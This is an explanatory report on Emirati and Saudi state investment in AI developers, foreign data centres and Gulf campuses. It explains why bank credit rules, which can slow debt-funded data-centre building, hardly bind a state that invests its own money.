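# Gulf state capital in AI infrastructure, and which levers reach it when credit rules do not

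## The Gulf funds and companies, and what financial regulation controls

Two Gulf monarchies, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, have become large investors in artificial intelligence. Their state-owned funds and companies put money into it through three channels. They buy shares in AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They pay for data centres in the United States and Europe. And at home they are building campuses, large sites where several data centres share a power supply. Nearly all of the Emirati money comes from Abu Dhabi, the emirate that holds most of the federation's oil. (Qatar invests in AI developers too, on a smaller scale.)

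Other governments have reasons both to welcome this money and to worry about it. Whether they can act depends on which levers they hold, meaning powers to stop, slow or set conditions on an investment or a purchase of chips. Financial regulation is an obvious candidate because it already governs much of the money that goes into large building projects.

### Why AI needs so much money

Training a model means running one calculation on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Answering users once the model is in use takes more chips. The chips need buildings, cooling, and about as much electricity as a city uses, and somebody has to pay for most of this before the customers arrive.

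Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) put Anthropic's spending on computing at no less than $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. The $65 billion that the company raised from investors in May 2026 would cover a little over four years of that spending if it stopped growing.

Building costs even more. Abu Dhabi is building a campus that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*, put the cost at around $30 billion. That is about $6 billion a gigawatt, which looks too low to include the chips, since estimates for a fully equipped gigawatt are usually several times higher. The figure probably covers either only the land, buildings and power, or only the first part of the site.

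Money for such a project comes as equity, which buys a share of ownership, or debt, which the borrower must repay with interest. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, with $3 billion from shareholders and $7 billion from lenders at 7% interest. The lenders collect $490 million in the first year whether the building is full or empty. Shareholders keep everything left over after the lenders are paid, but they lose their money first if the project does badly. Because they take more risk, shareholders want a higher return than lenders do, so most builders prefer to borrow as much as lenders will let them.

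### Who the investors are

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, usually financed by oil income or budget surpluses. Two of the five investors below are sovereign wealth funds. The other three are companies that the funds set up or bought into, and these companies do most of the direct dealing with the AI industry.

| Investor | Owners or partners | Who leads it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
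| Mubadala | Government of Abu Dhabi | Khaldoon Al Mubarak, chief executive | $385 billion in assets at the end of 2025 |
| G42 | Shareholders include Mubadala, Silver Lake and Microsoft | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chair | Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake |
| MGX | Mubadala and G42, as founding partners | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chair | $49 billion in its first fund |
| Public Investment Fund (PIF) | Saudi state | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, chair | About $900 billion |
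| Humain | PIF 51%, Aramco 49% | Tareq Amin, chief executive | $2.6 billion in cash from Aramco during 2026 |

**Mubadala** is the oldest of the Abu Dhabi bodies here. The Government of Abu Dhabi is its only shareholder, according to the Milken Institute's profile of its chief executive, *Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak*. Al Mubarak has run it since 2002 and also holds several state posts, including special envoy to China. Mubadala's assets grew by 17% in 2025, and its returns averaged more than 10% a year over the past five and ten years, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Mubadala records growth in assets, proceeds and deployments in 2025*. AI is only part of what it does. Asia Asset Management's *Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala's assets grow 17% in 2025* (2026) reports that 42% of its portfolio is in private equity (shares in unlisted companies), 20% in public markets and 17% in property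 and infrastructure. The fund invested 143 billion dirhams (about $39 billion) during 2025, according to its results statement, carried by the business news site Zawya.

**G42** is an operating company that sells AI and cloud computing and is developing the Abu Dhabi campus. Gulf News reported that Mubadala became a shareholder by handing over two businesses, the IT company Injazat and the data-centre operator Khazna. American investors followed. *G42*, a page on the website of the US private equity firm Silver Lake, lists the company as a current investment, held since 2021. Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion for a minority stake and a board seat.

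Both Americans were still there at the end of 2025. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* called Microsoft a minority shareholder and listed Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Egon Durban, Silver Lake's co-chief executive, among the directors. (The same statement praised a $15.2 billion "strategic investment by Microsoft". That sum is what Microsoft plans to spend in the UAE as a whole from 2023 to 2029, and the $1.5 billion for G42 shares is only a small part of it.)

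Microsoft invested in G42 after the company promised to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. American officials had thought G42 too close to China. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in remarks quoted by the Associated Press (2024). The American share may still grow. In September 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held preliminary talks with US companies about selling a majority stake.

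G42 also holds the majority of Khazna, a subsidiary that matters for the campuses. MGX and Silver Lake have become minority owners, according to MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*. They came in after the Emirati telecoms company e& had agreed to sell its 40% stake for $2.2 billion, which implies a value of about $5.5 billion for the whole operator.

**MGX** is the most frequent investor in deals with American AI developers and owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Abu Dhabi's council for AI policy announced the creation of MGX in March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as "foundational partners", according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its remit covers AI infrastructure, semiconductors, and AI models and applications, according to TRENDS MENA's *Abu Dhabi launches technology investment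 company MGX*. Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, who runs MGX, came from Mubadala, where he headed direct investments. Semafor reported that MGX aims to complete $10 billion of deals a year.

MGX invests outside money as well as Abu Dhabi's, so it is hard to classify as a sovereign wealth fund. Its first fund had raised $49 billion by July 2026, against a target of $45 billion, and its investors included institutions and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). The newspaper did not report how much came from the emirate. The fund is smaller than the $65 billion round that Anthropic raised that spring, so MGX can be an important shareholder in several developers without coming near to financing any of them alone. MGX aims to reach more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's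 *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed connects these bodies. He is a brother of the UAE's president, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser. He chairs G42, MGX and the council that announced MGX, which develops and carries out Abu Dhabi's AI policy, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX second board meeting*. Five of the six people at that meeting (Sheikh Tahnoon, Al Mubarak, Peng Xiao, the lawyer Martin Edelman and Jassem Al Zaabi) also appear on G42's board. Silver Lake's announcement of its investment in G42 identified Al Zaabi as chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance.

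It is hard, then, to say where the government stops and the investor starts. MGX is still an investment firm, with outside investors who expect a return and a New York office that employs veterans of venture capital and private equity. But a foreign government that negotiates with G42 over chips, or examines an MGX shareholding, deals in both cases with the same man, who is also responsible for the UAE's security policy.

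**PIF** is Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and more than twice the size of Mubadala. PIF set up **Humain** in May 2025 to carry out the kingdom's AI plans. Humain builds data centres, sells cloud computing, trains an Arabic language model called ALLaM and makes AI applications for industry. It also invests, and bought shares in xAI in early 2026.

PIF was Humain's parent and main source of money until the autumn of 2026, when Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, took 49%. Abdel Azim (2026) reported in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* that Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 in return, along with AI, computing and digital assets. Humain now has a second large shareholder, but the Saudi state controls both PIF and Aramco.

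Humain plans far more data-centre capacity than Saudi Arabia has. In September 2026 it spoke of 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030. Two months later, the announcement of the Aramco deal gave a figure of 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the same year, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. The official count that Hancock cited put all the data centres in Saudi Arabia at 467 megawatts in early 2026, so the larger figure means building more than six times that in under five years.

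### What financial regulation does

Credit rules are financial regulations that limit how much lenders may lend, to whom, and on what terms. They exist because lenders mostly use other people's money. A bank lends out deposits, an insurer invests premiums it will need to pay claims, and a pension fund invests its members' retirement savings. If a borrower fails, those people can lose money, and if enough borrowers fail at once, governments may have to rescue the lenders.

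For banks the main tool is the capital requirement. A bank must fund part of every loan with its shareholders' money, so that they absorb the first losses and the depositors do not. Under the Basel framework, the international standard that most large countries follow, the minimum is

capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

where the risk weight is a percentage that rises with the danger of loss. An ordinary loan to a company without a credit rating has a weight of 100%, so a loan of $1 billion ties up at least $80 million. A loan to a single project still under construction, which describes many data centres, has a weight of 130% in the standard version of the rules and ties up $104 million. (Extra buffers push the real figures higher.) Shareholders' money is expensive, so a bank facing a higher weight charges more interest or lends less. The requirement does not forbid the loan; it changes the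 price. A separate rule does work as a ceiling: a bank may not normally have more than a quarter of its core capital at risk with one borrower or group of connected borrowers.

Supervisors also issue guidance on lending to companies already deep in debt. In 2013 the three US banking regulators warned banks about loans that would leave a company owing more than six times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Guidance has less force than law, but examiners are likely to object if a bank ignores it. Supervisors can also drop guidance much more easily than a legislature can repeal a law, and two of the three regulators withdrew from this guidance in December 2025.

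Insurers and pension funds are relevant because they buy bonds and other debt, and sometimes shares in infrastructure. European insurers that use the standard formula must hold capital against a fall of roughly 39% in the value of most listed shares and 49% in that of unlisted ones, so a stake in a private AI company ties up a lot of their capital. Pension fund rules vary more between countries. Some countries cap what a fund may put into unlisted or foreign assets, while others only require trustees to diversify and act prudently.

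### Credit rules as a brake on AI

Financial regulation is not specific to AI, but some people see it as a possible way to slow AI down, either because they fear a financial crash or because they fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. Many companies that build data centres do not earn enough to pay for them, so they borrow. Much of the lending comes from regulated institutions, directly or through funds they invest in. If a supervisor raised the risk weight on data-centre loans from 130% to 200%, these institutions would need $160 million of capital for each billion dollars they lent, up from $104 million, and some projects would no longer be worth building.

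Financial regulation appeals to people who want AI spending to slow down because supervisors already have staff, legal powers and access to lenders' books. Supervisors do not need to judge whether a given AI model is dangerous, and they can restrict lending before construction begins.

Using financial regulation to slow AI faces serious objections even without Gulf capital. Supervisors have a mandate to keep lenders solvent, so one that tightened rules to slow a technology would invite a court challenge. Lending can also move from banks to private credit funds, which operate under lighter rules. And the richest technology companies can pay for much of their construction out of profits.

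The mechanism also acts only on debt. If stricter rules cut lending to the $10 billion data centre in the earlier example from $7 billion to $4 billion, the project would need $6 billion of equity instead of $3 billion. Most builders could not raise the extra $3 billion, but one with a sovereign wealth fund among its shareholders might.

The Gulf investors do have some contact with financial regulators. ADGM's *MGX Fund I LP*, an entry in the public register of Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, records MGX's first fund as a "Qualified Investor Fund", a type for professional investors. But rules for these funds mainly protect the people who put money into them, and the regulator is an institution of Abu Dhabi, whose government owns Mubadala. This leaves open what can constrain a state that invests its own money.

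## Where Gulf money enters: shares in AI developers, data centres abroad and campuses at home

The ways to constrain a state investor depend on what it buys. MGX has invested in OpenAI, in a data-centre company in the United States and in a campus in Abu Dhabi. These investments fall under different laws and give MGX different powers.

The sums also differ in how firm they are. Some projects are only announced, so the partners have described a plan. Committed money has been promised by an investor, sometimes with conditions. Paid money has already bought something. Headlines often mix these categories, and a project with a large announced figure can have only a small amount paid.

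### Shares in AI developers

A private AI developer raises money in rounds, selling new shares at a price based on a valuation it agrees with investors. One or more investors lead the round by negotiating the terms. An investor who puts in $1 billion at a valuation of $100 billion, including the new money, owns 1% of the company. Later rounds create more shares, so that stake shrinks unless the investor buys more.

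MGX appears to have invested in OpenAI six times, since Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026) called the latest purchase its fifth follow-on. The Abu Dhabi Media Office described an earlier one, made in 2025 when OpenAI was valued at $300 billion, as "an additional major investment". MGX has also taken part in large secondary transactions in OpenAI shares, according to The National (2026). These are purchases of existing shares from employees or earlier investors, so the money goes to the sellers and does not pay for new computing.

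The latest purchase was part of a round that OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March 2026, with $122 billion "in committed capital" at a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI named MGX as one of six co-leads. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that most of the money came from three technology companies, with Amazon agreeing to invest $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. Of Amazon's $50 billion, $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, so more than a quarter of the $122 billion was conditional when OpenAI announced it.

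OpenAI did not publish MGX's share, but the other figures limit it. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank account for $110 billion of the $122 billion, and individual investors for more than $3 billion, which leaves about $9 billion for everyone else. That roughly matches Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026), which described a portion of about $10 billion with MGX and four others as co-leads. An equal split among those five would give MGX $2 billion, or 0.23% of OpenAI, but other funds also took part, so its share may be smaller. MGX could also have taken more than an equal share, but $1 billion to $2 billion seems most likely. The total value of its six purchases is not public.

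Semafor reported that Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, then later changed its mind. MGX already held shares by February 2026, when it co-led a $30 billion round at a valuation of $380 billion. In May it joined, but did not lead, a $65 billion round at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic's announcement, published by GIC (2026), the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund that was one of the round's leads, included MGX in a long list of "significant investors". Investors had promised $15 billion of the $65 billion earlier, so $50 billion was new.

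Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, and MGX, already a shareholder, bought more. The shares closed that day at $97.17. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that this gave MGX an unrealised gain of about $20 billion (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). MGX still owned the shares, so it would get the money only by selling them, at whatever price they then fetched.

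The Associated Press valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at that close. MGX's stake must have been worth more than its $20 billion gain, so MGX owned more than 1.1% of the company. The exact share depends on what MGX paid. If its average purchase price was a quarter of the closing price, for example, the stake was worth about $27 billion, or 1.5% of the company.

That is hard to reconcile with the only reported size for any of the purchases. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to put "hundreds of millions of dollars" into the February round. Even $900 million invested at a $380 billion valuation would have grown to about $4 billion by the listing, a gain of little more than $3 billion. The May round is unlikely to explain the rest, because Anthropic's value less than doubled between May and November. MGX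 would have needed to supply some $20 billion of the $50 billion in new money, and an investor that large would probably have been a lead investor. Either MGX bought a good part of its stake before 2026, when the shares were far cheaper, or its February investment ended up much larger than Bloomberg's sources expected. The second is possible, since the round grew from $20 billion to $30 billion.

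### From xAI to SpaceX

The third developer, Elon Musk's xAI, announced on 6 January 2026 that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion above its target, from investors including the Gulf funds MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority (xAI, 2026). Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) reported that xAI did not disclose how much each investor contributed or how the total was split between debt and equity. There is no reliable estimate of MGX's contribution.

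Humain did disclose that it invested $3 billion in the same round, and called itself a "significant minority shareholder" in xAI, in a press release that Zawya carried. Within weeks, on 2 February, SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI with its own shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to the research firm Sacra, which cited Reuters. Humain's round had valued xAI at $230 billion, so its $3 billion bought about 1.3% of xAI, which became about 0.26% of the combined company after the merger.

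PIF, Humain's parent, holds a much larger stake of its own. Its filing with the US securities regulator for the end of September 2026 lists 154 million SpaceX shares worth $23.25 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Saudi Arabia’s Wealth Fund Has 80% of Its U.S. Stock Portfolio*, calculated that this was about 1.1% of the company and four-fifths of the US-listed shares that PIF reported.

How PIF came by the shares is unconfirmed. It reportedly owned just under 1% before SpaceX went public in June 2026, and Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026) reported that it had ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of shares in the listing. The two reports fit together reasonably well. Just under 1% would have been a little less than 130 million shares, which leaves at least 24 million to explain, and at the listing price of $135 those would have cost about $3.2 billion.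 (Some of them could instead be Humain's, if PIF counts its subsidiary's holding as its own.)

At the merger, xAI made up a fifth of the combined company's value. On that split, a little under $5 billion of PIF's $23 billion stake is an investment in an AI developer, and the rest is in rockets and satellites.

| Date | Buyer and company | Size of the whole round or listing | Gulf investor's part | Stage |
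|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | MGX in xAI | $20 billion | Undisclosed | Paid; now SpaceX shares |
| January–February 2026 | Humain in xAI | Same round | $3 billion | Paid; now SpaceX shares |
| February 2026 | MGX in Anthropic | $30 billion | "Hundreds of millions" during talks | Paid |
| March 2026 | MGX in OpenAI | $122 billion | Undisclosed; probably $1 billion to $2 billion | Committed |
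| May 2026 | MGX in Anthropic | $65 billion | Undisclosed | Paid |
| June 2026 | PIF in SpaceX's listing | $75 billion | Ordered $1 billion to $5 billion | Shares received not confirmed |
| November 2026 | MGX in Anthropic's listing | $81 billion | Undisclosed | Paid |

### What the shares give their owners

The Gulf holdings look like what lawyers call passive stakes, meaning shareholdings that come without board seats, special access to information or a say in decisions. OpenAI's announcement mentions no board seat or other special right for MGX, and neither do the accounts of MGX's other purchases or of Humain's. The contracts are private, however, and could grant rights that the companies have not disclosed. Investors that co-lead a funding round, in particular, often negotiate for regular financial information.

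The Gulf stakes are also small. Semafor observed that SpaceX's prospectus did not name its Gulf shareholders because they fell below the reporting threshold. SpaceX's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), shows 8.2 billion class A shares, the kind that PIF holds, and 5.3 billion class B shares. Companies usually create a second class to give founders extra votes. If each class B share carried ten times the votes of a class A share, a common ratio, PIF's 1.1% of the shares would carry only about 0.25% of the votes.

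Owning shares in a developer does not guarantee access to its models either. A few weeks after MGX joined the $65 billion round, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

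MGX therefore has a claim on the developers' profits and has helped to pay for computing that they choose, rent and run. OpenAI can spend MGX's money in Texas, Norway or Abu Dhabi. Because MGX has backed three rivals, its return depends less on which of them wins. Holding stakes in all three may also reduce its influence, since each developer has reason to be careful about what it tells an investor that owns part of its competitors.

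### Data centres in the United States and Europe

In the second channel, the investor owns buildings and electricity connections. In many data centres, the landlord supplies the site, power and cooling, while the tenant brings its own chips and decides what they compute. A Gulf fund can therefore own the whole building without having access to the machines inside it.

MGX's role is least clear in Stargate, the best-known project. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced that Stargate would spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States over four years. The four companies were to supply the first equity, with SoftBank responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The press reported at the time that MGX intended to contribute up to about $7 billion, but the partners did not publish a breakdown.

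Stargate has since become a name for a collection of separate contracts, and MGX is hard to find in them. When OpenAI described its data-centre partnerships in March 2026, it listed Oracle, SoftBank and SBE (SoftBank's energy company), and mentioned MGX only as an investor in OpenAI. MGX may still have paid towards the American sites, but the $500 billion is a poor guide to Emirati spending, and MGX's part is best treated as announced rather than confirmed.

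BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, set up the AI Infrastructure Partnership in September 2024 with Microsoft, MGX and Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), a firm that BlackRock was then buying. The partners aimed to raise $30 billion in equity and to invest up to $100 billion including debt. Nvidia and xAI joined later. As a founding partner, MGX has a say in choosing the investments, but the size of its own contribution is undisclosed.

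Its first big purchase was Aligned Data Centers, an American company that builds and runs data centres for large cloud companies and newer firms that rent out AI chips. The partnership, GIP and MGX announced the deal in October 2025 at an enterprise value of about $40 billion, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad. That figure includes the company's debts as well as its shares, so the buyers did not have to pay all of it in cash. Aligned had 50 campuses, mainly in the United States and Latin America, with more than 5 gigawatts of capacity running or planned.

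The purchase of Aligned was announced in October 2025, though *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI* (Tolomia, 2026) wrongly gives that month as the completion date. The purchase was complete by November 2026, and Varghese reported that MGX and its partners had committed a further $5 billion to expand the business. Aligned is the firmest of MGX's large data-centre investments because the company has changed hands. MGX invested both through the partnership and under its own name, and how much of Aligned it owns by each route is undisclosed.

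Because MGX and its partners own all of Aligned, they can together appoint its directors, decide where it builds next, choose tenants and sell the business, none of which a 1% shareholder can do. MGX has to agree these decisions with BlackRock, and each site remains subject to the law of its host country. Even so, MGX is much closer to controlling Aligned than it is to controlling OpenAI or Anthropic.

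In France, MGX is working with Nvidia, the state investment bank Bpifrance, and Mistral, the country's leading AI developer. In 2025 they announced a campus near Paris with a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. The plan now includes a second site and could reach 3 gigawatts across the country. Mistral is to have priority access to the computing. If the partners build the sites, Emirati money will support a European developer that competes with the three American companies in MGX's portfolio.

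MGX also invests in companies outside these channels. For instance, it co-invested when Silver Lake bought 51% of the chip designer Altera, and it has backed Databricks, which helps businesses use AI on their own data.

### Campuses in the Gulf

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power that the leading AI systems use, according to a figure cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh want some of that computing power on their own soil, so they also fund campuses at home, the third channel for Gulf money.

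Abu Dhabi's campus, planned at 5 gigawatts, is the larger of the two efforts. Its first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, a name news reports often use for the entire campus. G42 announced Stargate UAE in May 2025 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. G42's subsidiary Khazna is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The partners planned to start the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the campus's planned capacity, in 2026.

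The chips came late in that schedule. In early June 2026, *SpaceX IPO means more to the Gulf than you might expect* (Hancock, 2026) reported that the UAE had received its first shipment of Nvidia chips for the campus only weeks earlier. G42 could spend the intervening year on land, buildings and power, which need no American permission, but it could not run the campus's computing until the chips arrived.

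The other four gigawatts are much less certain, because a campus of that size is built in stages and can stop growing at any of them without anyone cancelling it. The 5-gigawatt figure is a better guide to how much land and power Abu Dhabi is prepared to offer than to how many chips will ever run there.

Saudi Arabia's programme is further behind its targets. All the data centres running in the kingdom in early 2026 together had only about a quarter of the 1.9 gigawatts that Humain alone plans for 2030.

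Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast, shows how such plans change. In February 2025 the Saudi developer DataVolt signed a deal, backed by about $5 billion, for a first phase of 1.5 gigawatts there, to be running by 2028. In September 2026 DataVolt and Humain started construction on 100 megawatts, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Those 100 megawatts are due in 2028, one-fifteenth of the capacity originally planned by then. They belong to a phase of 360 megawatts, and 1.5 gigawatts is now the planned size of the whole campus, with no date given.

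Humain's other projects are also small next to its target. In January 2026 it arranged financing for up to 250 megawatts, according to EnterpriseAM. In October it added a plan with Nvidia for 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). These figures may overlap, because a financing agreement and a customer contract can cover the same building, so adding them would probably overstate what Humain will build.

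Humain's largest computing customer is xAI, with a planned 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia, more than a quarter of Humain's target for 2030. Humain also bought $3 billion of xAI's shares and is a customer for its chatbot, Grok. Each deal makes the others look stronger, but if xAI's growth slowed, Humain could lose rent while its xAI shares fell in value.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has also signed up. In November 2025, AWS and Humain announced plans for a facility in Riyadh with up to 150,000 AI chips, which AWS would manage. Together AI, an American company that rents computing to software developers, is another customer. Signed customers give Humain some assurance of income before it builds, but a contract for future capacity does not show that the capacity exists.

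Most of the named users of the Gulf campuses are American, and American companies will run many of the machines. This gives them control over the software and accounts, but less control over the site. The land, buildings and power supply belong to companies owned or backed by the Emirati or Saudi state, under that state's law. In a dispute, an American operator could lock its Gulf landlord out of the system from abroad, but the landlord could block access to the site and cut off the electricity.

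| Channel | Where the chips sit | Who operates them | What the Gulf owner controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI developers | Wherever the developer rents or builds, mostly in the United States | The developer and its cloud suppliers | Its own shares, which it can vote or sell; no published board seats or say over models |
| Data centres in the United States and Europe | At Aligned's sites in the Americas; later at the planned French campuses | Usually the tenants, who bring their own chips | With its partners: building plans, choice of tenants and sale of the business |
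| Campuses in the Gulf | In Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia | OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE; Humain or customers such as AWS at Saudi sites | Land, buildings, power and physical access; sometimes the chips themselves |

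## Why credit rules do not bind an investor spending its own money

A financial regulator that wants fewer data centres can restrict the banks that lend to the companies building them, but it has no power over the companies themselves. Other decisions have to follow the restriction before a company decides not to build. When a state pays with its own money, most of those decisions never arise.

### How a credit rule stops an ordinary project

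Take a private builder that means to borrow most of the cost. A credit rule affects its project in four steps:

1. The regulator raises the capital that a bank must hold against the loan, or caps the share of the cost that the bank may lend.
2. The bank charges more interest or lends less.
3. The builder pays more of the project's income to the bank, or puts in more of its own money, so each dollar of its own earns less.
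4. If that return falls below the builder's hurdle rate, the lowest expected return at which it will go ahead, the builder drops the project.

The third step is arithmetic:

return on equity = (project return − debt share × interest rate) ÷ equity share

The project return is what the whole project earns in a year, before interest, as a percentage of its cost. The two shares add up to 1.

The hypothetical $10 billion data centre described earlier has $7 billion of debt at 7%. If it earns 10%, or $1 billion a year, the builder keeps $510 million after paying $490 million in interest, a 17% return on its own $3 billion. In this example, the builder needs a return of 15%, and a state considering the same project needs 8%.

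| Who pays (invented figures) | Debt share | Interest rate | Return on equity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder, before the rule | 70% | 7% | 17% | Goes ahead |
| Builder, debt capped | 50% | 7% | 13% | Stops |
| Builder, loan repriced | 70% | 9% | 12.3% | Stops |
| State, wholly in equity | 0% | None | 10% | Goes ahead |

The builder has little room to borrow less or pay more interest. To earn its 15% return, it must borrow at least 62.5% of the cost if interest is 7%, and it can pay at most about 7.9% interest if it borrows 70%.

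Borrowing raises the return only while the project earns more than the interest rate. If the data centre earned 5%, the builder with 70% debt would have $10 million left after interest, a return of 0.3%, while an owner without debt would still earn 5%.

There is good evidence that tighter credit rules reduce investment by ordinary companies. *The Real Effects of Bank Capital Requirements* used loan records from the Basel II period, when the capital a bank had to hold against a loan varied with both the bank and the borrower. A 1 percentage point increase in the requirement cut lending by 2.3% to 4.5%. Companies could replace only some of the lost credit with loans from other banks, and when the requirement on their loans rose by 1 percentage point, they reduced their capital spending by 2.7% and their workforce by 0.8%.

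Raising the risk weight on data-centre loans from 130% to 200%, as in the earlier example, would add 5.6 percentage points to the capital requirement. By simple multiplication, lending to these borrowers would fall by 13% to 25% and their capital spending by about 15%. These figures are a rough guide at best, since the effect may not grow in proportion to the requirement.

In theory, the debt cap in the table should not have stopped the project at all. Equity is safer when the lenders have a smaller claim ahead of it, so shareholders who wanted 15% with 70% debt should accept about 11.8% with 50% debt, and the project would pay them 13%. (The 11.8% keeps the average cost of debt and equity together at 9.4%, where it was before the cap.)

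Real companies seem to be less flexible. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) found that companies' required returns average 3 percentage points more than their cost of capital, and that companies deliberately keep them steady. When the cost of capital changes by 1 point, the required return moves by only about 0.25 points, according to a chart the National Bureau of Economic Research published with the article. The capped builder would also have to find another $2 billion of equity. Repricing the loan does more direct damage because it takes money out of the project, which would matter even to a builder with a flexible hurdle rate.

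### What changes when a state pays

If Abu Dhabi pays the full $10 billion itself, the regulator has no loan to restrict. With a debt share of zero, the formula reduces to the project return, which is 10% both before and after the rule. The state still builds because that return exceeds its own hurdle rate of 8%.

The rule may even help the state. Before the rule, the borrowing builder earned 17% on its equity and could afford to outbid the state for land, electricity and chips. Once builders like that drop out, these inputs may get cheaper. If the data centre cost 5% less and earned the same income, the state's return would rise from 10% to about 10.5%. A credit rule could therefore reduce total building while increasing the share that states own.

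A state with spare cash can also fund projects that the rule would have stopped, by supplying the missing $2 billion of equity or by lending at a lower rate than the bank.

Private borrowers can get around bank rules too, though supervisors have some ways to follow them. After US regulators issued their 2013 guidance on loans to heavily indebted companies, the largest banks cut this lending the most while nonbanks increased theirs, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (2016), a study by New York Fed economists. The nonbanks also borrowed more from banks over the same period, possibly to fund the new loans, so some of the risk probably returned to the banks.

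The OCC and FDIC gave the shift to nonbanks as one of their reasons for withdrawing the guidance in December 2025, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025). They could instead have tightened the rules on bank lending to nonbanks. Regulators have no similar option for a state's oil income, because that money does not start as a bank loan.

Credit rules would still slow a good deal of AI construction. Large US banks had promised about $450 billion in business loans to "AI-adjacent" industries by late 2025, equal on average to 25% of a bank's core capital, according to the Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Borrowers had drawn only about $150 billion of it. The category is broad and includes software companies, chipmakers and electricity companies that may have little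 to do with AI. The same article cites JPMorgan analysts' estimate that AI companies have issued about $1.2 trillion of debt, so much of the borrowing happens outside the large banks.

Some banks are becoming cautious without a new rule. In spring 2026, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and others were reaching their internal limits on data-centre risk, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*. JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG had spent months trying to spread a $38 billion loan package for data centres tied to Oracle, and some banks reportedly tried to sell their loans at a discount. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that at least one lender in Europe took the European Central Bank's questions about AI as a hint to be careful with data-centre loans.

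A state that uses no debt at all is a pure case, and the three channels differ in how close they come to it. When MGX buys shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, it uses its own money, so a credit rule does not affect the purchase, though it would affect any borrowing by the developer. For data centres abroad, the plans of MGX's AI Infrastructure Partnership with BlackRock allow for up to 70% debt, the same share as the private builder in the example, so a credit rule would lower MGX's return there as it would any other investor's. The campuses at home can be built entirely with state money, but their owners do borrow for some of them.

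### Why a rise in interest rates is different

Interest rates still affect a state that credit rules do not bind. When Abu Dhabi puts money into a data centre, it gives up the return it could have earned on US government bonds, which is its opportunity cost. When those safe bonds pay more, the riskier data centre must also offer a higher return to be worth the investment.

Suppose the state's 8% hurdle rate consists of a 4.5% yield on safe bonds and 3.5 percentage points for risk. If the yield rises to 7%, the hurdle rate becomes 10.5%, and the state should turn down the 10% project even though it borrows nothing. If a credit rule leaves the bond yield at 4.5%, the hurdle rate stays at 8%.

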